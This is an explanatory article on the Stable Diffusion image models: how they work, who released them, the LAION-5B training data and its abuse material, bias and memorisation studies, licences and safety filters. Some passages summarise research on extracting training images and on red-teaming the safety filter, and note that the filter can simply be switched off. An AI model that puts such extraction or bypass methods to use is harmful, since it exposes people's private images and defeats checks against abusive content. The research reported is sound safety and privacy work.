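# Stable Diffusion: the open image model, its misuse and the copyright lawsuits

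## How Stable Diffusion works, who made it and how its versions differ

Stable Diffusion is a family of computer models that make pictures from written descriptions, called prompts, such as "a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse". Researchers at LMU Munich and at Runway, a company that makes AI tools for video, developed the first version with computing power from the London start-up Stability AI. That version came out on 22 August 2022.

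OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and the rival service Midjourney could already do this and had found large audiences by that summer, but they ran only on their owners' servers. The makers of Stable Diffusion published its model weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. Weights that anyone can download are called open weights. With these and the code, people could run the model on a home computer, alter it, or train it further on a small set of their own pictures, which is called fine-tuning. Stable Diffusion became a test case for open release because people could do all this and nobody could recall the copies afterwards. It also became a test case for copyright because its training images came from the public web through a list called LAION-5B.

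### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, meaning that it makes images by removing noise step by step from a compressed version of the picture. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* to reduce the computing power that diffusion models needed. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels. Training the most powerful of them took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on one graphics chip, and producing 50,000 samples took about five more days. Much of that computation went into detail that no viewer would notice. Rombach and colleagues therefore used one network to compress pictures and trained another to generate them in compressed form.

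The compressing network is an autoencoder, made up of an encoder and a decoder. In Stable Diffusion's first version, the encoder turns a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each, and the decoder turns such a grid back into an image. The grid is the "latent" in "latent diffusion". It has 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer than the image's 786,432 (512 × 512 × 3 colour channels). The compression loses some detail, and Rombach and colleagues warned that this could become a bottleneck for tasks that need pixel-level accuracy.

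To find out how much to compress pictures, Rombach and colleagues trained models that shrank each side by a factor of 1 (no compression), 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Training was slow at factors of 1 and 2, and at 32 too much of the picture was lost. After two million training steps, the factor-8 model scored 38 points better than the uncompressed model on FID, a standard measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones. But each model was trained on a single chip, which could handle only 7 images per step for the uncompressed model, against 64 for the factor-8 model. The experiment therefore measured what each model could achieve on the same hardware, which was the useful comparison for a university group.

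Next comes the denoising network. To train it, the researchers encode an image as a grid z₀, pick a noise level t at random from 1 to 1,000, and mix in a grid ε of random numbers:

zₜ = αₜz₀ + σₜε

As t rises, α shrinks and σ grows, until almost nothing of the picture is left. The network receives the noisy grid, the noise level and the caption c, and has to predict the noise. Its training loss is the average squared error of that prediction, over all images, captions, noise levels and draws of noise:

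L = E[ ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖² ]

Learning to predict noise lets the network generate pictures, because the mixing formula can be reversed to recover the picture from the noise: z₀ = (zₜ − σₜε)/αₜ. When the noise is heavy, the network's estimate of the picture is vague, something like an average of all the pictures that could lie underneath, so generation takes many small steps instead of one.

The caption enters through the text encoder, the network that turns a prompt into numbers that steer image generation. Version 1 uses one called CLIP ViT-L/14, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures with their captions. It cuts the prompt into at most 77 pieces, or tokens, and outputs 768 numbers for each. The denoising network takes these in through a mechanism called cross-attention. At several layers, it computes a "query" Q for each place in the grid, and a "key" K and a "value" V for each token,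 and then combines them:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Here d is the length of a query. Each place in the picture receives a weighted mix of information from the tokens, with most weight on the tokens whose keys best match its query. Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder of their 2021 text-to-image model together with the denoising network. For Stable Diffusion, the developers used CLIP, which was already trained, and left it unchanged.

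A model trained in this way follows prompts only loosely. The remedy is classifier-free guidance, a technique that Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans devised at Google. For a share of the training examples (10% in the later rounds for Stable Diffusion) the developers blank out the caption, so that the same network also learns to denoise without one. During generation the program asks for two predictions at every step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt ∅, and exaggerates the difference:

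ε* = ε̂(zₜ, t, ∅) + s · [ε̂(zₜ, t, c) − ε̂(zₜ, t, ∅)]

When the scale s is 1, the formula gives the ordinary prediction. Larger values make the pictures follow the prompt more closely but leave them somewhat less varied. When Rombach and colleagues tested their text-to-image model on a standard set of captioned photographs, a scale of 1.5 nearly halved its FID, from 23.31 to 12.63 (lower is better).

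Suppose a user enters the prompt for the astronaut on the horse and keeps the default settings of the script published with version 1. CLIP converts the prompt into its table of numbers. A random number generator, started from a "seed" that the user can choose, fills a 64 × 64 × 4 grid with noise. The denoising network makes its two predictions, and the program combines them with s set to 7.5, works out a provisional clean grid, and mixes back slightly less noise than before. The program runs these steps 50 times. The early rounds settle the layout, such as roughly where the horse and the sky are, and the later ones add texture and edges. The decoder then turns the finished grid into a picture of 512 by 512 pixels in a single pass. The program doesn't look up a training image at any stage. Running it again with the same seed, prompt and settings gives the same picture, while a new seed gives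 a different one.

### Who built the first version, and who released it

Credit for Stable Diffusion has been disputed almost since its launch, and the dispute later mattered in court. The fullest account is in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the High Court of Justice's judgment in a case the picture agency Getty Images brought in London.

The research came from CompVis, Björn Ommer's computer vision group at LMU Munich, where Robin Rombach worked. Patrick Esser, another of the paper's five authors, was at Runway. CompVis published the code and weights for its own latent diffusion model on 21 December 2021, a day after the paper appeared, and an improved model followed in April 2022. Stability was not responsible for either. It became involved through an agreement between Rombach and Emad Mostaque, Stability's founder and chief executive, that let Rombach and a colleague use a computing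 cluster Amazon Web Services provided to Stability. Training took about 150,000 hours of chip time, worth about $600,000 at market prices. Ommer credited the extra computing power and training examples with producing "one of the most powerful image synthesis algorithms".

On 10 August 2022 Stability announced a first release, to researchers only. It said the model needed less than 10 gigabytes of graphics memory, within reach of a good gaming computer, and made a picture in a few seconds. The public release came on 22 August. Versions 1.1 to 1.4 appeared on CompVis's pages at GitHub, a site for sharing code, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Stability's announcement linked to those pages and recommended DreamStudio, the company's commercial website, where customers could use version 1.4 on Stability's computers instead of their own.

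Getty argued that Stability had published the downloadable model, and had some good evidence for this. In June 2022 Mostaque was seeking money for "our cutting edge open image model" and telling Amazon that the CompVis team was "part of team stability now". In July he wrote in a chat that "we" would release the model on both CompVis's and Stability's GitHub pages. Stability had also admitted in its defence that it "launched" Stable Diffusion.

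Mrs Justice Joanna Smith found that Stability had not published versions 1.1 to 1.4 on the CompVis pages and had no direct liability for their release there. She read the "we" and "our" as the language of collaborators, and gave more weight to what happened in August. The Stability GitHub page that Mostaque had mentioned was not there at the launch, and both announcements sent readers to CompVis. The licence named "Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser and contributors" as copyright owners, and Rombach did not join Stability until that autumn. By contrast, Stability released version 2.0 in November on its own pages, under a licence that named Stability. Stability was responsible for version 1 as offered through DreamStudio and through its API, a service that lets other companies' software call the model.

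This finding is narrower than it may sound. The High Court of Justice accepted that Stability had funded the work, taken some part in development and publicised the launch. But Getty had given up any claim that Stability was jointly liable with CompVis, and without such a claim, funding or even commissioning the work would not have been enough. The evidence was also thin. No witness could describe how the release had come about, and Stability dropped Richard Vencu, who had worked on its training infrastructure, the day before he was due to testify. The judge declined to hold his absence against the company because the documents already pointed in its favour.

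The model spread quickly. By 17 October 2022, according to Mostaque and his company, DreamStudio had more than 1.5 million users, who had made over 170 million images, and people had downloaded the open version more than 200,000 times. The judgment cites these figures from the news site TechCrunch. They date from the week the company announced a $101 million fundraising, and they exclude images made on private computers, which nobody could count. By comparison, OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's tools produce 4 billion images a week, or 170 million about every seven hours.

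### The versions

"Stable Diffusion" is the name of several models that use the same general approach but have different weights. The table lists the main releases. Size is the number of weights in the denoising network alone.

| Version | Release | Size | Usual resolution | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1–1.4 | August 2022 | 860 million | 512 × 512 | CLIP ViT-L |
| 1.5 | October 2022 | 860 million | 512 × 512 | CLIP ViT-L |
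| 2.0 and 2.1 | November and December 2022 | 865 million | 512 × 512 or 768 × 768 | OpenCLIP ViT-H |
| SDXL 1.0 | July 2023 | 2.6 billion | 1024 × 1024 | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-G |
| 3 Medium | June 2024 | 2 billion | 1024 × 1024 | both SDXL encoders and T5-XXL |
| 3.5 Large | October 2024 | 8.1 billion | 1024 × 1024 | as for 3 Medium |
| 3.5 Medium | October 2024 | 2.5 billion | up to about 1440 × 1440 | as for 3 Medium |

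Versions 1.1 to 1.5 are successive training stages of one design. The release of 1.5 caused a dispute. Version 2.0 kept the design almost unchanged, but Stability trained it from scratch on a new set of images, with much of the sexual material filtered out. Stability also replaced OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, a text encoder trained on public data, so prompts that had worked well with version 1 could give quite different results. For 2.1, Stability adjusted the filter and trained the model further.

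SDXL (described in *SDXL*, 2023) was a larger change. The denoising network tripled in size and used two text encoders. Its developers trained it on pictures of many shapes, whereas earlier versions had been trained only on squares, and an optional second model, the refiner, could add fine detail at the end. SDXL Turbo, a faster variant released in November 2023, was trained to imitate in one to four steps what the full model does in dozens. That month Stability also released version 1.6, but only through its own services. It never published that version's weights, so not every model called Stable Diffusion has open weights.

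With version 3, which Stability's researchers set out in a paper in March 2024, the old denoising network went altogether. That network was a U-Net, a design that shrinks its input and enlarges it again. Its replacement is a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, which treats patches of the picture and tokens of the prompt as two streams and lets each influence the other at every layer. In the U-Net versions the text could act on the picture, but the picture could not act on the text. The noise works differently too. Under the new scheme, called rectified flow, picture and noise blend along a straight line as t goes from 0 to 1:

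zₜ = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

The network learns to predict the direction of that line, ε − z₀. A straight path is easier to follow in a few large steps than a curved one. Rombach had pointed out in 2021 that compression loses detail, and the developers addressed this by giving each cell of the grid 16 numbers instead of four. A third text encoder, Google's T5-XXL, helps mostly with long prompts and with lettering in the image, and users whose computers are short of memory can leave it out.

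Medium, the first version 3 model with open weights, came out in June 2024 and disappointed users, who shared its images of mangled human bodies. Stability later conceded that the model had fallen short of the company's standards. Version 3.5, released that October, made small changes to the architecture, mainly adding a normalisation step inside the attention layers that makes training more stable and fine-tuning easier.

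### Stability AI since the launch

By the time version 3 Medium was released, Mostaque and the researchers who had led the work on Stable Diffusion had left Stability. Mostaque and Cyrus Hodes founded the company in 2019, and the success of Stable Diffusion brought in $101 million of investment in October 2022, at a valuation of about $1 billion. But running and training models cost far more than the company earned from them. In 2023 Hodes sued, alleging that Mostaque had tricked him into selling his 15% stake for $100. Mostaque resigned as chief executive on 23 March 2024. Rombach, Esser and Andreas Blattmann left in the same period and founded Black Forest Labs, a German company whose FLUX models compete directly with Stable Diffusion.

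Prem Akkaraju, who had run the visual effects company Weta Digital, took over in June 2024 and turned Stability towards the entertainment industry. Universal Music and Warner Music became partners in late 2025. Both invested in a $76 million funding round in August 2026, along with Sony Music and the games publisher Electronic Arts. Dina (2026) reports in *Universal, Warner and Sony just bought into an AI model* that the round brought the total raised under Akkaraju to $232 million and that Stability disclosed no valuation. The company now describes itself as a maker of tools for professionals in music, gaming and entertainment, which Dina calls a narrower brief than it once had.

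Stability AI's home page now opens with Stable Audio, its sound generator, and lists image, video and 3D models further down. Stable Diffusion 3.5 is two years old, and no numbered version appears to have followed it. Black Forest Labs, meanwhile, released FLUX 3 Image, which makes pictures at up to 4K resolution, on 2 October 2026, according to Sina's *生图AI模型FLUX 3 Image发布* (2026).

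## What the LAION training data contains and what the models took from it

Stable Diffusion's training images came from a public list, which is why outsiders know much of what they do about its training. The list, LAION-5B, contains the web addresses and captions of 5.85 billion images. LAION, a non-profit registered in Hamburg, published it on 31 March 2022, and Stability donated computing support around that time. CompVis had trained an earlier model on LAION's first list, which had 400 million entries.

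### From web page to training run

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how they built the list from Common Crawl, an archive that saves around 3 billion web pages in each roughly monthly snapshot. Their software searched each page's code for images with alt-text, the description a website supplies for screen readers and search engines, and used that text as the caption. Few people write alt-text for machine-learning models, and some of it is just product names or search keywords.

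About 300 rented machines downloaded the images. The team threw out captions of fewer than five characters and image files under 5 kilobytes, and then applied the main filter, OpenAI's CLIP. CLIP converts a picture into a list of numbers u and a caption into a list v. The cosine similarity of the two lists measures how well they match:

sim(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

LAION scored how well the text in each pair matched the image. English pairs had to score at least 0.28, and all other pairs at least 0.26. Around 90% of the 50 billion candidates failed. Of those that passed, 2.32 billion had English captions, 2.26 billion had captions in other languages, and 1.27 billion had text whose language the software could not identify. Because the test measured only this match, a stolen photograph with an accurate caption would pass.

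LAION tried to filter out illegal images but kept offensive ones and labelled them, so that users could decide whether to use them. Each entry has a score for the likelihood of sexual content (the detector flagged 3% of images) and another for the likelihood of a watermark. Schuhmann and colleagues "strongly" recommended using the list only for academic research. By the time their paper came out in October 2022, Stability was already selling access to a model trained on the list.

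Stable Diffusion's developers used three parts of the list: the English part, 170 million high-resolution images, and 120 million images that a simple formula, applied to CLIP's numbers, predicted people would find beautiful. CLIP therefore shaped version 1 in several ways. It determined which pairs entered the list, supplied the numbers for the beauty score, and still encodes the user's prompt. OpenAI never published the images on which it trained CLIP, so nobody outside the company can trace what preferences CLIP introduced.

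The list contains image addresses but no images, so anyone who wants to train on it must first download the images. By Stability's account, which the High Court of Justice recorded, training involved downloading a copy of each image and storing it on Amazon's servers. During training, the computers retrieved the stored images and made temporary copies in the graphics chips' memory. Deleting a picture from the web after the download would not have removed either copy.

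A model card is a document published with a model that states its training data, limits and intended uses. The cards for Stable Diffusion version 1 named LAION-5B as training data and warned that it contained adult material. The version 2 cards also mentioned violent and sexual content and described a filter. The SDXL cards omitted this information, although both sides in the London case agreed that SDXL was also trained on parts of LAION-5B.

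### Child sexual abuse material in the list

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory published a search of LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material, or CSAM. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several methods. Microsoft's PhotoDNA computes an image fingerprint that survives small alterations and compares it with those of known abuse images. Cryptographic hashes identify exact copies of known files. Thiel then searched for close neighbours of known images and used classifiers to find new candidates. The researchers did not look at the material. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, they reported matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where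 possible.

404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported that the search found 3,226 suspected images and that outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them. Even the larger number is about one entry in 1.8 million. The finding matters partly because people had believed, as Fortune (2023) described, that image generators could produce abuse imagery only by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from innocent pictures of children. Thiel didn't reject that explanation, but he wrote that the abuse images "likely" had some influence too, though not necessarily a drastic one. He worried especially about identical copies of an image, which reinforce pictures of particular victims.

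LAION (2023) answered that its datasets "offer only links to content on the public web". That was accurate, but people who had downloaded the linked pictures still had copies on their disks. LAION took down LAION-5B and its predecessor on 19 December, the day before the report came out. It later complained that it had heard of the findings from the press rather than from Stanford. However, 404 Media found public chats showing that LAION's leaders had known since 2021 that such images might be in their data.

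LAION released a cleaned list, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) says it compared hashes of its images and links with 16.2 million from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with others from Thiel, then removed 2,236 matching links. Comparing hashes let LAION delete entries without opening them. It also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose private information about children. The new list has 5.53 billion pairs and comes in two editions. The stricter edition excludes everything that scores above 0.45 on LAION's scale for sexual content, about 3% of the original.

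The figure of 2,236 links is an upper bound only for known material, because hash lists contain only images that somebody has already catalogued. LAION therefore goes too far when it says the figure refutes claims of many thousands of links. LAION also argues that more than half of the links were probably dead by December 2023, but the developers of Stable Diffusion downloaded their images in 2022, when more of the links may have worked. Of the 1,714 entries that matched Thiel's hashes, 788 were in the English part of the list, which mattered most for Stable Diffusion. How many of them were used to train a given version depended on its filter. Nearly all the images Thiel detected scored above 0.95 for sexual content, so the filter for version 2.0, which had a limit of 0.1, should have excluded almost all of them.

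Deleting addresses from the list did not change the weights of models already trained on it. The Stanford report therefore recommended that people stop distributing models trained on LAION-5B where feasible, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). When Re-LAION-5B appeared, Thiel praised it and said that the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". That week Runway removed an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. This was version 1.5, then nearly two years old, and Runway could not delete the copies on other people's computers.

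### Stereotypes, copied or amplified

Researchers began testing Stable Diffusion for social stereotypes within weeks of its release. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) generated 100 pictures for each of ten occupations, using the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by the occupation, and compared the results with US labour statistics. They sorted the pictures by averaging CLIP's numerical representations of photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender, then assigning each generated face to the group with the nearest average. By this measure, 99% of the software developers were white, compared with 56% in the labour statistics. All the flight attendants were women, although women are only a slight majority in that job. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks, and the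 model made most chefs white and most cooks non-white, although in the US a larger share of cooks than of chefs is white.

Sorting faces with CLIP is a weakness because CLIP has its own biases and also guides the model being tested. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues avoided assigning a gender or ethnicity to invented people. They generated portraits for 146 professions, had other programs describe each picture in words, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned women or men. Among captions with a gendered word, 38% mentioned women for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for version 2 and 20% for OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Women hold an average of 47% of US jobs in these professions. A second program, which answered a question about each person's appearance, gave almost the same shares, though fewer than half of its answers contained a gendered word.

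For *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023), Bloomberg had people classify the perceived gender in more than 5,000 pictures. Women made up 3% of the judges and 7% of the doctors in the pictures, compared with 34% and 39% in the United States. Women were overrepresented in only four occupations, all low-paid: cashier, dishwasher, housekeeper and social worker. Bloomberg also found darker skin concentrated in low-paid work, but the comparison with government data is less exact because Bloomberg measured skin tone and the government records race. The three studies used different prompts and ways of classifying people, so their agreement on gender is unlikely to result from one method.

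All three compared pictures with the workforce. None of them shows whether the model exaggerated its training data or just reproduced a skew that was already there. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, could test this because LAION-5B was public. For 62 occupations they compared T, the percentage of women in training images whose captions named the occupation, with G, the percentage in generated images. They defined amplification as the increase in distance from an even split:

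A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Women were 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those in the generated ones, so A = 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points. This amplification disappears when the generated images are compared only with training images whose captions contain no gendered words, because women were also about 10% of the engineers in those. Such captions are closer to what a user types when the prompt is just "engineer". People write captions differently from prompts, and tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. For example, 68% of the captions of female mechanics contained a gendered word, against 30% for male mechanics.

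Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison for all the occupations, with 500 images for each of four prompts:

| Training images used for comparison | Prompts | Average amplification in version 1.4 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | Short test prompts | 12.57 |
| Captions without gendered words | Short test prompts | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | Short test prompts | 6.76 |
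| Both restrictions together | Short test prompts | 4.35 |
| Any caption naming the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 |

The last figure slightly understates the amplification, because some captions specify the person's gender. For captions that leave gender open, the figure was 2.05. Some amplification remains, and it varies with the wording: "A portrait photo of an attorney" gave mostly men and "A photo of an attorney at work" mostly women. Still, most of the apparent amplification came from comparing dissimilar texts. Seshadri and colleagues could not separate out the effect of the text encoder, because CLIP's training data are secret. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) points to the encoder as a source of bias. In versions 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1, prompts that left gender open gave pictures closer to those for masculine prompts than to those for feminine ones, and the pattern was already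 present in the encoded text.

Whether the workforce is the right baseline depends on the question. To find out what training did to the data, researchers need to compare the images with the training set. Labour statistics are better suited to measuring how skewed the images are for the people who use and see them. An illustrator who asks for an engineer and gets a man nine times in ten has a skewed set of pictures whatever the training data contained, and a reader who sees them will not know what the captions said. US statistics are an awkward choice, though, for a model used worldwide. Bianchi and colleagues justified them partly by saying that the "foundational training dataset" came from the United States, which fits OpenAI's CLIP better than LAION's list. *Bias in Generative AI* (Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues, 2024) also used Google's image results as a baseline. It found that Stable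 Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E 2 all showed stronger gender and racial biases than either those results or the workforce.

These numbers describe versions from 2022, and there is less evidence about later ones. *BiasIG* (2026) tested eight open models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and SDXL Turbo. Apart from 1.5, the models were fairly balanced between men and women but did poorly on racial diversity, and pictures of several people together still followed stereotypes. The study did not test version 3 or 3.5, so the improvement on gender may not extend to them.

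Users can try to correct the skew through their prompts, with mixed success. Bianchi and colleagues found that adding "from diverse cultures" produced more varied software developers. It did not help with "terrorist", and a request for "a white poor person" still gave mostly dark-skinned faces. Findings on OpenAI's built-in safeguards for DALL-E 2 are also mixed. Bianchi and colleagues saw a range of skin tones and of masculine and feminine features in its images of workers, but Luccioni and colleagues found fewer women in its output than in that of either Stable Diffusion version. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting the training captions instead, so that they resemble what people type. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) tests how the sampling settings, which users of open weights control, change the gender of "lawyer" in version 2.1. It does not calculate a LAION baseline, because of the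 same mismatch between captions and prompts.

### Images the model can reproduce

A stereotype is a pattern spread over thousands of pictures. Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce a particular training image, or part of one, almost exactly. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, looked for it in version 1.4. They counted an image as extracted if the generated copy x̂ was close enough to the original x, pixel by pixel:

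√( Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² / d ) ≤ 0.15

Here d is the number of pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Under this strict definition, a new and perfectly recognisable picture of Barack Obama does not count, because it matches no single photograph.

Nasr and colleagues took the 350,000 most-duplicated images in the training set and generated 500 pictures from each image's caption, 175 million in all. Different seeds normally give different pictures, so if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they suspected a copy. They compared the pictures in 16 separate tiles so that a shared grey background would not count as a match. They then checked the suspected copies against the originals, confirming 94 with a numerical measure of image difference and a few more by eye, for a total of about a hundred. Most of the copies (58%) were photographs of recognisable people. Products for sale, logos and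 posters made up much of the rest. For 35% of the images, they found an explicit copyright notice that did not permit free use.

Why duplicates? A network trained on squared error does best by guessing an average. Given a noisy grid zₜ and a caption c, the ideal estimate of the clean picture is

ẑ₀ = E[ z₀ | zₜ, c ]

which is the mean of all training pictures that fit both. For "a dog" a great many pictures fit, and the random noise decides which way the result goes. But if a person's name appears in the captions almost only with one publicity photograph, copied across a hundred websites, the mean is that photograph, whatever the noise. Frequency matters too. The technical experts in the London case explained that a single image has little effect on the weights, because it competes with all the others in its batch. A hundred copies push in the same direction a hundred times per pass through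 the data.

Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion 1.4 had at least 100 near-copies in the training set, but they had deliberately searched among duplicates. So they also tried the 10,000 most unusual images and recovered none. The same method worked better on Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion weights and a smaller training set, where it extracted 23 of the 1,000 most-duplicated images and 3 of 500 unusual images that occurred only once. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to Imagen's size and longer training. SDXL's denoising network is larger than Imagen, so the low extraction rate for version 1.4 is a poor guide to SDXL.

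The experiment seems at first to conflict with evidence from the London trial, where Thomas Brox, Stability's technical expert, correctly argued that the weights cannot store the training set. He pointed out that the images listed in LAION-5B take up about 220 terabytes, some 64,000 times the size of the 3.44-gigabyte file that holds the version 1 weights (860 million numbers at four bytes each). That file has 0.6 bytes for each listed image, less than one letter of text. The comparison overstates the gap, because training used only parts of LAION-5B. But even for the 160 million training images that Nasr and colleagues counted, the file has only about 21 bytes per image, while an average image file in LAION-5B takes about 38,000.

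The weights have room for a few images, though. A hundred files of average size come to 3.8 megabytes, about a thousandth of the weights file. The 0.6-byte figure is an average, and training need not divide the space evenly. The experts on both sides accepted that a network can use most of its weights for general patterns and some for individual images, and that Stable Diffusion can produce near-identical copies. There was no evidence at the trial that it had memorised any of Getty's works.

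Removing duplicate images before training reduces memorisation, according to the survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), but doesn't eliminate it. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney's version 4 with far less computation than Nasr and colleagues had needed. Some were what Webster calls template verbatims, in which the model reproduces a training picture largely intact but varies part of it. Webster found these even in systems whose makers had removed duplicates. A shop's photographs of one phone case in a hundred different designs could have this effect. Software that looks for identical pictures would keep them all, even though the case, angle and background are the same in each.

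*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier attacks relied on aids such as known captions, access to the training set or large-scale filtering. LAION-5B gave researchers the first two, which is one reason they know much more about memorisation in Stable Diffusion than in its closed rivals.

Fine-tuned models can also memorise their training images. Someone who fine-tunes the model on twenty pictures of a friend shows it each picture many times, which has much the same effect as duplicates in the training data. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) presents a way to recover such pictures from fine-tuned models that people have posted online. Defences that act during image generation do not stop it, because the attacker has the weights and can run them without the defence.

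## Open weights: licences, filters and misuse

Anyone with a copy of Stable Diffusion's weights can run the model without its safeguards. Its developers and the websites that host it have still tried to limit harmful uses, and some of their measures have had an effect.

### Licence terms

Version 1 came with CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), a licence dated 22 August, the day of the public release. It belongs to the OpenRAIL family of licences, which allow free use and redistribution but forbid listed harmful uses. The list includes breaking any law, exploiting minors, harassing people, spreading falsehoods to harm others, and giving medical advice, but it does not include legal pornography. Anyone who passes on the model, or a fine-tuned variant, must impose the same restrictions on the next user.

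A copyright owner can enforce such terms only against people it can identify, and it usually can't identify someone who makes pictures on a home computer. The licence reserved a right to restrict misuse remotely and required users to make "reasonable efforts" to use the latest version. But downloaded weights have no link back to the developers, who could not switch off or update a copy. The *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022), which Stability used for version 2, kept the list of forbidden uses but dropped the duty to update.

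The June 2024 licence terms for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium led to a dispute about money. Non-commercial use was free, but small companies needed a "Creator" licence. This started at $20 a month and was open only to those with less than $1 million each in revenue and investment and fewer than a million monthly users, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium now available as open source* (2024). Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, refused to host anything built on version 3 until the terms were clearer, according to Landian News' *Stability AI Announces New License Agreement*.

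Stability AI (2024) soon gave way, allowing free commercial use in its Community License of 5 July to anyone with annual revenue below $1 million. Its *Select a license* still lists that threshold. In its *License Update*, the company acknowledged the confusion and promised never to ask people who followed the rules to delete their images or fine-tuned models.

| | OpenRAIL-M | OpenRAIL++-M | Community License |
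|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Version 1 | Version 2, SDXL 1.0 | Versions 3 Medium and 3.5 |
| Free commercial use | Yes | Yes | Below $1 million in annual revenue |
| Copyright permission | Irrevocable, subject to the terms | Irrevocable, subject to the terms | Revocable; users in breach must delete the model if Stability ends the licence |
| Forbidden uses | Fixed list | Same fixed list | A policy that Stability can change |

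That policy is now stricter than the OpenRAIL list. Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) prohibits content relating to sexual acts, including for people who run the weights on their own computers under the Community License. An adult who makes legal pornography at home therefore breaks the terms for version 3.5 but not necessarily those for version 1.5. The stated penalty is loss of access to Stability's products and services, which has little effect on someone who already has the file.

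### Filters on the output and on the training data

The code published with version 1 included a filter that used CLIP to compare each finished picture with a set of unwanted concepts, and replaced close matches with a black image. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando et al., 2022) found that the filter looked for sexual content and ignored violence. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described the filter as removing pictures that the user might not want, and noted that its settings were easy to adjust. The filter is separate from the weights, so people who want the blocked images can run the model without it.

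Filtering the training data changes the model itself, because a model has difficulty producing kinds of images it was not trained on. For version 2.0, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the developers used LAION's detector to remove adult images before training. The Verge reported at the time that Mostaque told users an open model could not include both children and sexual content. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds images of child sexual abuse and gets them removed from the internet. Its *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) offers some evidence that the filtering worked, quoting an offender who complained that version 2 made nudity of any kind much harder to produce.

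Ordinary users complained too. Some wanted nudes, and others found that pictures of people had got worse. The filter's limit of 0.1 was so strict that it also removed many harmless photographs of people. For version 2.1, the developers trained the model further with a limit of 0.98, according to its model card. This let in much more material, possibly including some of the abuse images that Thiel later detected.

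The argument returned when version 3 Medium produced mangled bodies, even for simple requests such as a woman lying on grass. Many users blamed the removal of nudes, reasoning that a model can't learn anatomy without images of bodies. Stability AI blamed body poses and words that were "too rarely seen in the training set". These explanations could both be true, since filtering could have made certain poses rare. But Stability did not say that it had, and testing this would require training the same model with and without the filter.

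Users can retrain the model to restore whatever the developers remove. Filtering therefore makes misuse harder for people who use the model as released, but much less so for those who can fine-tune it or download a fine-tuned variant.

### Rules on hosted services

Stability has the most control over its own website and API. It runs the software there, so it can block requests and close accounts, and its policy promises to report child abuse material to the authorities. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation found forum users complaining that online generators rejected the words they typed. The foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that some offender forums were banning members who tried to use cloud services, for fear that the activity could be traced. Offenders preferred models they could run offline, so the rules on hosted services kept them off those services without stopping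 the abuse.

### Version 1.5 and removal from hosting sites

Stability had little control over a model that others were free to publish. It was holding back version 1.5 when Runway posted the weights on Hugging Face on 20 October 2022. Daniel Jeffries, Stability's chief information officer, said the company had delayed the release because regulators and members of the public had asked it to do more to prevent illegal and harmful uses. Stability asked Hugging Face to take the weights down, alleging a leak of its intellectual property. Cristóbal Valenzuela, Runway's chief executive, replied that Runway's Patrick Esser was one of the model's creators and thanked Stability for donating the computing power. Stability withdrew the request.

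Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, too late to have much effect because other people had posted copies. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) put monthly downloads of version 1.5 on Hugging Face at over 3 million several months after the removal.

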